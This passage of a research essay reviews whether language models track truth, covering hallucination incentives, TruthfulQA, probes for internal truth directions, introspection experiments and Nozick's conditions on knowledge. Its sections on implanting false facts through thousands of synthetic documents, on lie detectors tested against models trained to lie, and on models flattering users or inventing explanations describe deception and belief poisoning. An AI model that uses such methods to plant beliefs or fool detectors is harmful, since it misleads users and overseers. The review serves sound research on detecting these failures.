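The bound applies only to base models, which have had no post-training. A program that looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" when it found none would never invent a birthday. It would not be calibrated in the sense above, but that would be harmless. Developers can likewise train a model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks an answer.

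Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves a model's expected score. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence it should have before answering. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, which is worse than the 0 for saying "I don't know".

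*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) replies that no reward can solve the problem. It describes transformers as "coherence engines" that fill gaps in their data with whatever continues the pattern, such as a plausible career for a scholar who doesn't exist. In this account, the pull towards coherence creates the falsehood, which is the reverse of Kelly's picture.

Their description of how models fill gaps is persuasive, but their conclusion goes too far. They argue that a transformer cannot decline to answer because it must always produce some continuation, but "I don't know" is also a continuation, and training can make it more likely. They reply that a model saying this would only be repeating a learned phrase, not detecting its own ignorance. As evidence, they cite tests in which an external program checked each claim against a structured store of facts and blocked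 every false answer. Those tests show that an outside check can work, but they don't rule out that better rewards in training could work too.

### Falsehoods that many people repeat

When a misconception is common, the model has seen plenty of text on the subject, but much of it is wrong. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. They distinguished two causes of error. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. It also answered that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which reproduced what people write. Lin and colleagues call this second kind of error an imitative falsehood. They predicted that larger models would make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the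 second.

The results matched this prediction. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same wording, so the wording did not cause their lower truthfulness.

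Two features of the test could have exaggerated the trend. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions partly because the largest GPT-3 model did not consistently answer them correctly, but this doesn't explain the trend in other model families. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favours small models that give vague answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers couldn't help.

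The trend has since disappeared, at least on multiple-choice questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a follow-up from January 2025, reports that among recent base models the more capable ones score higher. It leaves open whether this also holds when models write their own answers. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of a chat model's score comes from post-training.

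The right answers on this test can also often be identified from the options alone. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules, applied without reading the question, could pick the right option 79.6% of the time in the original multiple-choice version. A revised version with two options per question reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that six features of the wording, including length, hedging and the number of negations, are enough to identify the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score may therefore partly reflect a preference for long, cautious answers.

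Geometry alone also does badly at separating myths from facts. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested several automatic measures on the TruthfulQA answers, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection of the falsehood. A measure based on the angle between vectors scored 0.365 and a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another scored 0.311, so both tended to favour the misconceptions. The true and false answers to a question share much of their wording and subject matter, so both are close to the question in meaning. A language model has far more information than these measures use, but the result is a reason not to equate a good geometric fit with truth.

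Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on 50 statements, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the statements, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In two sets of results from an earlier study, people had accepted 63% and 51%. All 50 statements counted as false, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

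The models' answers also depended on what the user seemed to believe. They accepted more of the myths when these were introduced with the words "I truly believe". When the researchers supplied a model-written passage arguing for each myth, acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3 and 51% for Gemini, but fell to 4% for Llama 4. *MedRedFlag* (2026), which used real health questions containing false assumptions, found a related problem in GPT-5. It scored 88% for addressing the false assumption but 73% for accommodating it, so it apparently often corrected the mistake and then gave advice that went along with it.

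None of this shows that training filters out myths because they fit poorly with the rest of the data. Koopman and Zuccon point out that the training data may contain more text refuting the myths than supporting them. That is plausible for the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, since many who write about it do so to debunk it. A model that matched the frequencies in its data would then reject the myth without any filtering. Myths that nobody has debunked would be a better test.

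### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can control what a model reads about a falsehood by inventing the falsehood and teaching it to the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false facts to models, mostly to Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and academic papers, and the team trained Llama on these and an equal amount of ordinary web text.

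Some of the false claims were plausible, for example, that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were subtler technical errors, for example, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge, for example, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The team tested how deeply the model held each belief in three ways:

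- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact when a task only indirectly involves it? After learning that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, it should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven. It should also allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive a challenge? The team told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also had a second model argue against the belief over four turns.
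- **Internal representation.** Do the model's vectors for the false fact look like those for true statements? The team trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and then applied them to the implanted ones.

Most of the implanted beliefs did well on all three. The models defended them in debate, and in a test with another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference. The probes generally classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the real facts as false. When the team put a falsehood in the prompt instead, the model used it in tasks but often abandoned it under pressure.

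Blatant falsehoods took hold less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it in physics problems, but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The models that could define a haiku but not apply the definition were similarly inconsistent, but here the inconsistency exposed a falsehood. The team also trained stricter probes to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the implants but missed the most plausible ones, including every false event dated after the model's original training data ended.

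Slocum and colleagues could partly predict these differences. Before the training, they measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. The higher that probability was, the more firmly the model later held the belief, with an R² near 0.6 on most of their measures.

### Is this filtering?

Models hold blatant falsehoods less firmly than other falsehoods, which is the best evidence here for Kelly's idea that facts protect one another. A changed law of gravity conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites, while a false claim about a golfer's decision conflicts with very little. We would expect this result if such conflicts weakened the false belief.

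But the experiment doesn't show whether a model resists the cube law because it conflicts with other facts or only because the model has read the correct version so often. The inverse-square law is connected to many other facts, and it also appears in a huge number of textbooks. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need pairs of facts that the model has read equally often but that differ in how many other facts depend on them.

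The order of training also matters. Llama already had a settled picture of physics when it was trained on the false documents, which would make any conflicting claim harder for it to learn. If a model had learned an error first, the correction would be harder to learn for the same reason. Step 4 requires training to favor truths over errors while the model is still forming its picture of the world.

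Belief in the falsehoods was also stronger when the synthetic documents agreed closely with the invented world, and a wider variety of documents made the model apply the false facts more broadly. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents were made no difference, whereas earlier experiments had found small preferences for reliable-looking sources. For a model, Kelly's web of facts is roughly a large set of consistent and varied documents, and in this case the researchers had invented them.

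Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, though blatant falsehoods required more. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, so a relatively small amount of planted text can change what they say. Six test falsehoods took hold at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones. These figures come from concentrated training at the end, so they don't show how much text someone would have to scatter through the original data for the same effect.

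A later experiment suggests that training a model on one false fact can also impair its judgment about other things. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated the internal states of Qwen3-8B into words and counted how often terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. A model trained on one invented fact no longer showed these signs for that fact, but still did for other falsehoods. Its general test scores hardly changed, but models trained this way became worse at judging whether things were real or fictional, including invented places and materials they had never encountered.

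The model may have accommodated the false fact by loosening its standards for judging what exists. Or it may simply have learned from thousands of fabricated documents that unfamiliar names in a factual style belong to real things. Either way, the model kept the false fact and lost some of its sound judgement, which is the opposite of what filtering should do.

### Does hallucination fall with scale?

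A single hallucination rate is a poor test of Huh and colleagues' prediction that hallucinations will decline with scale, because the rate depends both on how many questions a model can answer correctly and on how it responds to the rest. The table shows results for two hypothetical models on the same 100 questions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 24 |
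| "I don't know" | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong answers as a share of those not right | 50% | 80% |

The larger model hallucinates less overall because it can answer more questions correctly. But when it can't answer correctly, its output is a made-up answer 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the smaller model. Someone who asks mainly about obscure subjects would get fewer made-up answers from the smaller one.

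Scale should improve the first of these quantities. A larger model can store more of the facts in its data, and errors like GPT-3's multiplication should become rarer. But for arbitrary facts, the bound applies to any learning method, so more parameters can't supply a birthday that is missing from the data. More text supplies some missing birthdays, but it also introduces new people whose birthdays it mentions once or not at all. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* makes its prediction only for data that leave out little, so these gaps don't contradict it. For the same reason, the prediction doesn't apply to many of the questions on which models hallucinate.

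The second quantity depends much more on what developers reward. A base model imitates writers, who rarely mention that they don't know a fact such as someone's birthday. Post-training can teach a model of any size to abstain or to guess. On TruthfulQA, larger models used to be less truthful than smaller ones and are now more truthful. This reversal only weakly supports Huh's prediction, because developers also changed the training data and methods in between.

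A fair test would compare models of several sizes that had the same training data and post-training, and report both quantities for each. It would also separate arbitrary facts from misconceptions. If the larger models made fewer false claims only because they had memorised more birthdays, that would be evidence of better storage. Evidence that models converge on reality would have to come from questions where the training data contain a popular falsehood and enough other facts to show that it is false.

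## Do models carry an internal mark of truth, and can they report it?

A model that repeats a myth may still represent it internally as false. Training rewards the model for continuing a flat-Earth post as its author would, so the output can't show whether the model's internal vectors distinguish that post from an astronomy textbook. If they do, that would give Kelly's argument some support, because training would have taught the model to separate true statements from false ones without anyone labelling the text as true or false.

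### Finding a truth direction

Researchers look for this separation with probes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used short, undisputed statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To find where Meta's Llama 2 models might store a statement's truth, they ran a model on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced individual vectors with the corresponding ones from a run on the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the vectors at the end of the sentence pushed the model towards labelling the false statement as true, so they fitted their probes there.

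Their simplest probe subtracts the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference, (2, −1), is the candidate truth direction. A new statement with the vector (4, 2) differs from the midpoint between the averages by (2, 0.5). Its score is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5, which is positive, so the probe classifies it as true.

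A probe that works on one subject may have found something peculiar to that subject, so the next test is whether it works on another. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes fitted to comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this result against a classifier given only the wording of the statements, which scored 49%, about the same as guessing, compared with 97% for the probes. But a probe fitted only to statements that one number is larger than another correctly classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion model, and 55% in the 70-billion one. In the smaller model, it had probably learned something like whether the first number is larger.

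True sentences also tend to be more probable text, so a probe could be detecting probability instead of truth. The two can differ in negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark therefore fitted another probe to likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims. This probe did worse than chance on datasets where false statements were more probable than true ones, so the models represent more than how plausible a text sounds.

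In the last test, Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the model's vectors for false translations and had the model label each statement true or false. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones. With a direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. The reverse intervention, subtracting the direction from true statements, scored 0.97. The model's labels evidently depend on this part of its representation. However, the direction for likely text also scored 0.70 on false statements. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, so the intervention is weaker evidence of a mark specific to truth than the transfer results are.

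### A probe without labels

These probes need people to label the statements, so they can't find truths that the people don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already developed a method that needs no labels. It takes a yes-or-no question, attaches each answer in turn, and gives each version a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no). It then looks for the direction that minimises

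[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. Giving the two versions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produces a loss of 0.01, while giving both 0.5 produces 0.25 and giving both 0.9 produces 1.45. Before fitting the probe, the method subtracts the average vector for each answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes".

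The probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe with access to labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the team put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Such prompts hardly affected most of the other models, so this is one example of a model retaining correct information while answering wrongly.

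Features other than truth can also minimise this loss. If every question came with a stranger's opinion, for example, "agrees with the stranger" would also be opposite for the two answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method finds the most prominent feature left after the subtraction, which need not be knowledge. The loss also stays the same if every true answer is swapped with its false counterpart, so consistency alone can't show which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy.

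### Why predicting text might produce a mark of truth

It isn't obvious why a model trained only to predict text should distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to cluster together in text, as do false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so recognising the first falsehood helps a model predict the second.

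Suppose each text in a corpus names the capitals of two countries. In 80% of the texts both capitals are right, and in the other 20% the writer picks both at random from a list of 100 cities. A model that has memorised the capitals is given a text's statement about the capital of France and must then complete "The capital of Japan is". The table gives the best probability for the model to assign to "Tokyo", depending on whether it takes the first statement into account.

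| What the text gave as the capital of France | Ignoring the first statement | Checking the first statement |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 80.2% | 99.8% |
| Rome | 80.2% | 1% |

After "Rome", the model can infer that the writer is picking at random, so every city is equally likely. Checking whether the first statement is true lowers the average loss on the second capital from 1.41 to about 0.93. Training therefore favors models that represent whether the text so far has been true.

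Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on texts of this form, with 512 subjects and 99% of the texts true. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that stage it gave the right second answer even when the first statement was false. At around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate the true texts from the false ones. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident of the correct answer after a false statement.

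The layer roughly averages the vectors for the subject and its attribute. After training, the vectors for a matching pair such as France and Paris partly cancel, while those for France and Rome leave a larger remainder. The model then rescales the result to a fixed length. A large remainder takes up most of that length and leaves less for the signal that predicts Tokyo, so the prediction becomes less confident. The team proved that, in a simplified version of the model, a linear probe can separate true from false only after this rescaling.

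When only one text in a thousand was false, the mark appeared later in training. When no texts were false, it did not appear in the fully trained model. A model trained on a corpus cleaned of every error might therefore learn the same facts without learning to recognise errors.

In these experiments, "true" describes only the attribute that the training data usually give for a subject. If most texts called Rome the capital of France, the same process would mark "Paris" as false. Once a text has said something false, the model uses the mark to give the correct answer less probability. This helps it predict errors better rather than filter them out.

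### Does real text have this pattern?

Ravfogel and colleagues checked the hypothesis against about 2,900 real news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. Excluding the uncertain events, about 2.1% were false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were scattered at random across articles.

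This is weak evidence, because these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that a planned strike did not take place, the strike is labelled "false" even though the sentence is true. The clustering may reflect articles about cancelled or denied events. A better test would use statements that fact-checkers had found to be false, grouped by document.

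The team's tests with language models are more persuasive. They trained small standard transformers on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. These models also memorised first and separated true from false later. In Llama 3 8B, which was already trained on ordinary text, a linear probe distinguished true from false statements about the languages people speak with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The model gave the correct language about 4.6 times more probability after two true sentences than after two false ones. After false sentences, moving the model's internal vectors towards the average for true statements made the correct answer more probable again.

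The hypothesis predicts this, but a model that imitates any pattern in its prompt would also produce more falsehoods after reading some. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a mark of truth could arise and don't claim that large models use it.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

An earlier explanation, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), is that writers who tend to be truthful may also share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The paper suggests that a model can group these writers into a truthful "persona", infer which persona fits a prompt, and continue the text in that persona. This would produce effects like the preference for newspaper-style biographies described above.

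Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. A probe could predict from Alpaca's vectors for a TruthfulQA question whether the answer would be truthful, before Alpaca had written any of it, with an accuracy of at most about 70%. Since about 61% of Alpaca's answers were untruthful in a related test, always predicting "untruthful" would have done nearly as well. The probe still beat guessing on a score that accounts for this imbalance, but the signal is modest.

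They then trained Alpaca further on correct answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. An automatic judge rated 74% of its new answers truthful, up from 39%, and human judges rated 58% truthful, up from 32%. But on a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers carried over to that set more clearly, lowering truthfulness to 31%. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from learning the form of its correct answers, since "no" is often right.

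Their experiment with invented arithmetic shows the mechanism more clearly. Several "agents" wrote equations, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. An operator might truly mean addition and falsely mean subtraction. When some agents were truthful about nearly everything, the model expected a truthful agent to be right about an operator it had never seen that agent use. When no agent was that consistently truthful, the model gave false answers for the most truthful agent, because the agent most similar to that one had used the operator wrongly.

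Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's vectors, whichever type of agent was "speaking". The model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the agent. If large models do the same, they could contain the correct answer to a question and still give the wrong one whenever the context suggests an unreliable writer.

Ravfogel's model had no names or styles to learn from, so a mark of truth can form without personas. Real text contains personas as well as the kind of clue Ravfogel's model used, and a model could use both. Personas are riskier to rely on, because a fraudster can copy the style of a medical journal. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features their models rely on may be superficial.

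### What else might the direction mark?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that a probe can easily learn to detect something other than truth. They rebuilt probes designed by Azaria and Mitchell, using a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes classified scientific statements, a subject they had not been trained on, with 81% to 83% accuracy. When the statements were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. The probes may have learned to detect whether the ideas in a sentence belong together, as "earth" and "orbit the sun" do with or without the negation. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%.

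Later work answers part of this objection. Marks and Tegmark found that fitting a probe to statements together with their negations made it transfer better, and that probes transferred better in larger models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that layer depth also matters. Probes fitted to plain statements labelled almost all negated statements incorrectly in layers 4 to 10, but handled them well in the middle layers. A model may first represent which ideas belong together and process the effect of "not" in later layers. This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used the last few layers, where the model should already have processed the negation.

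Telling truth from common belief is harder. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, and they concede that their probes may therefore detect what is commonly believed or easy to verify. Nearly everyone who mentions Denver's location gets it right, so the true statements in their data are also the commonly believed ones. To separate the two, researchers need statements about which most people are wrong.

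Probes mostly classified the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted in Llama 3.3 as true, so the internal mark of truth followed the training documents rather than the facts. The probes may have correctly detected what the model had come to believe. In that case, a truth direction indicates what a model believes, and whether those beliefs are correct is a separate question.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) include accuracy and coherence among the requirements for a representation to count as a belief. They suggest that researchers first establish a method on true beliefs and then extend it to systematically false ones. This order makes sense because accuracy is the only check available at the start. But researchers then can't use the method's early success as evidence that the model's beliefs are generally true, because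 they chose the test statements for their truth.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Most probes classify every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a model may have no information for or against a claim, and that a probe should be able to indicate this. Their example is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both places are invented. They wrote similar statements about drugs and word meanings, mixed them with true and false ones, and tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

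Ordinary probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even after the researchers gave them the option to abstain. Their accuracy also dropped on new subjects. The researchers' own probe transferred better. It combines three classifiers, for true, false and neither, and uses every word in the sentence instead of only the last. Moving the models' vectors along this probe's direction for "true" favoured correct words over random ones about 2.8 times as strongly as using the direction from Marks and Tegmark's method. A method by Bürger and colleagues had nearly as large an effect (0.41 compared with 0.44), but its classifications transferred less well than those of the researchers' probe.

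Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one line. The design of the classifiers may explain part of this. Each classifier has to separate its own kind of statement, true or false, from both the other kind and invented statements. If the invented statements lie off to one side, both directions tilt away from them, even if the true and false statements lie along a straight line.

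The invented statements may well be separated from the others merely because "Staakess" is a string of letters the model has never seen. The third class might then mark unfamiliar names rather than missing knowledge. Real but obscure facts, such as a village councillor's middle name, would be a better test. The researchers recognise that their invented statements need further validation.

The criticism of two-way probes holds regardless. If a probe scores a claim halfway between true and false, the model may lack information, or the probe may fail to detect what the model represents.

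### One mark of truth or several?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to explain why earlier probes sometimes worked and sometimes failed. They propose that some directions inside models mark truth in many subjects and others in only a few. Their main tests used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical and unethical behaviour. A probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others.

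Such a probe rates "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, just as it does a correct statement of water's boiling point. Readers of Tolkien would agree, but this means the mark can depend on what is true within a body of text.

The probes failed when the model gave a user the answer the user favoured. The researchers first asked the model a science question on its own, then asked it again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and favoured another answer. They counted a switch as a lie. Probes fitted to the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

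But a model that switches answers may not be lying. If a user with a doctorate in mathematics favours answer A, that is some evidence for A, and the model may now represent A as correct. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same difficulty with personas. When a prompt makes a model assert something new, the model may be lying, its belief may have changed, or it may be playing a part without believing anything. A probe that detects no lie is wrong only in the first case.

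A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists, but the probe could do well without one. If one direction marked truth in geography and a separate one marked truth in ethics, their sum would classify statements in both subjects correctly, even though the model had no general mark of truth. The team's interventions also suggest that the model may not use the general direction to produce true answers. Moving the vectors along the directions for particular subjects made the model more confident of correct answers, while moving them along the general direction made it do slightly worse.

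Post-training affects the mark as well. Probes fitted to factual, logical and similar statements detected the switched answers better in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). Ying and colleagues suggest this change helps explain why chat models flatter users. Probing a finished assistant, like observing its behaviour, may therefore not show what broad training alone produced.

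### Probes under role-play and deliberate lying

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes detect false statements or just unreliable speakers. They had three models answer as conspiracy theorists who reject established facts, and checked 8,916 of the answers by hand. Many of the eight existing probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The failures were worst when the same character gave both correct and incorrect answers, because a probe could then no longer succeed just by recognising that the character was unreliable.

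*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) traces one kind of probe failure to how researchers fit the probes. If the model is always instructed to answer correctly during fitting, "true" and "as instructed" have identical labels, and no amount of such data can show which one the probe has learned to detect. When the model is later instructed to give a false answer, the probe may track the instructions instead of the truth, even though a different probe could still recover the truth from the same vectors. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

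Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. He then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, according to their written reasoning. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only the fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, still did well, with 82% accuracy. Cooney attributes this partly to having picked models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

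### Claude's account of its own answers

Kelly relies instead on what the model says about itself. According to Kelly, Claude describes correct answers as more complete, satisfying and coherent. When he questioned its use of "feel", it replied that it detects a gradient in which true things have more weight. He gives no transcript, so readers can't tell how much his questions suggested the reply.

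In machine learning, a gradient is the quantity a training procedure uses to adjust a model's parameters. A model doesn't compute one while answering a question. Claude may have used the word loosely to mean leaning towards some answers, but it may also have picked a technical term that sounded right in a conversation about neural networks.

People have long written that a solution "clicks" or that the pieces "fall into place". A model trained on their accounts can produce similar descriptions without observing anything in itself, much as it can describe the taste of coffee. Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that a model asked what it believes only needs to give a reasonable answer, and they doubt it would examine its own vectors to find one. Post-training may also encourage a model to talk about itself in a particular way.

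Experiments can test whether models can ever observe their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey took a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's vectors during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that someone might inject a thought, and he asked whether it noticed one. Because Lindsey knew what he had injected, he could check the model's answer. Nobody can check Claude's remark about a gradient this way.

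The models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. In Lindsey's example, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything about capital letters, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. This is good evidence that some of a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state, although the failures in the other 80% of cases show that this dependence is unreliable.

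*Latent Introspection* (2026) later found signs of the same ability in open models that usually denied noticing anything. The injection made "yes" more likely, but not enough to change the usual answer. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it detected nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which a small amount of extra training let models detect up to 95.5% of injections without false alarms and identify 71.2% of concepts they had not been trained on. Training can apparently enable models to report a signal they already have.

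However, a model can detect that something is unusual without observing a particular thought. *Latent Introspection* cites work in which models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a matching change to the text they were reading, so they may have detected only that something was odd. Lederman and Mahowald examined a related explanation, in which the injection makes the earlier text look improbable to the model and the model responds to that mismatch. A model that correctly names the injected concept must have some further information, but it may still lack the kind of access to its own states that its words suggest.

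Even an accurate report can include invented details. When Claude called an injected thought "overly intense", Lindsey warned that this description might be an embellishment prompted by the wording of the question. Models also make up reasons for their answers. *Latent Introspection* cites 2023 research in which a biasing feature of the prompt determined a model's prediction, but the model's explanation gave a different reason. The descriptions "more complete" and "more satisfying" could also be invented, whether or not there is a real signal behind them.

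Researchers could test Kelly's report by changing the internal mark while leaving the text alone. They would show a model a false answer, move the model's internal vectors along a truth direction, and ask how complete the answer seems. As a control, they would make an equally large change in an unrelated direction. If only the change along the truth direction made the model describe the answer as more complete, its description would depend on the mark. If the description depended only on the answer's wording, the model would probably be repeating how people talk about insight.

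Repeating the test on a model with an implanted false belief would show how reliable the feeling is as evidence of truth. A model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F might sincerely report that 450 feels more complete than 350. The report would accurately describe the model's internal state even though the belief is false.

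## What would show that a model tracks the truth, and why is that hard to test?

To test whether a model's beliefs track the truth, researchers need cases where the training text conflicts with the facts. They can then check whether the model's answers match the facts or the text.

### Nozick's conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of truth-tracking in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account, a person knows a claim if

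1. the claim is true,
2. the person believes it,
3. the person would not believe it if it were false, and
4. the person would believe it if it were true.

The fourth condition excludes some people who are right by luck. Suppose a newspaper's morning edition correctly reports that a minister has resigned, and every later edition prints a false denial. Someone who saw only the morning edition believes the truth, but she would have believed the denial if she had bought the paper an hour later.

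Nozick also keeps the person's method fixed. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine, and she would still believe he was well. But she does know he is well, because she found out by looking, and she would have seen it if he were ill. For a language model, answering from memory and answering after a web search are different methods, and one can track a fact that the other misses.

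A standard objection, from Ernest Sosa, is that the third condition is too strict. A woman drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her block of flats and believes it will soon be in the basement. If the bag had snagged on the way down, she would believe the same thing, so she fails the condition. Yet most people would say that she knows where the bag is going. Sosa prefers to require that the belief could not easily have been false, a condition now called safety.

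### A mayor who loses an election

Suppose a model's training text ends on 31 March, when Ana Ruiz is mayor of a small town. In June the town elects Tom Hale. If someone asks in July who the mayor is, a model with no access to the news answers "Ruiz", which is false.

The same answer was true in May, but it already failed Nozick's third condition, because the model would still have named Ruiz if she had resigned in April. The May answer does better by Sosa's standard, because mayors rarely leave in the middle of a term. In July, a model could avoid the problem by answering that Ruiz was mayor at the end of March and that an election was due in June.

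The model also does well on the claim that Ruiz won the previous election. If she had lost, the local papers would have named someone else as the winner, and the model would have learned that name instead. The model can meet all four conditions here just by repeating its texts, because the journalists who wrote them had already tracked the result. A correct answer to such a question therefore doesn't show that the model is filtering.

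By contrast, the model would answer 1540 for the inn even if the inn dated from 1620, because forty websites copied the 1540 date from the guidebook. Evidence for step 4 of the argument has to come from questions like this one, where most of the text on the subject is wrong.

### Inherited constraint and live routes

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes two ways facts can constrain an answer. An answer has derivative answerability if people corrected the source texts against the facts and the effects of those corrections survived training. It has live answerability if a new discrepancy with the facts can still change it. Ruiz's old victory reaches the model through its training text, but Hale's can reach it only through a live route, such as a web search.

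What a model learns from text depends on the standard people used to correct that text. Reynolds gives the example of propaganda, which propagandists revise to suit the party line or the audience. A model trained on propaganda learns from those revisions, but they don't bring its answers any closer to the facts.

A live route also isn't enough to guarantee a correction. Reynolds lists five things that a system needs in order to catch and repair a fresh error. In the case of the mayor, they are as follows:

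- News of the election reaches the system.
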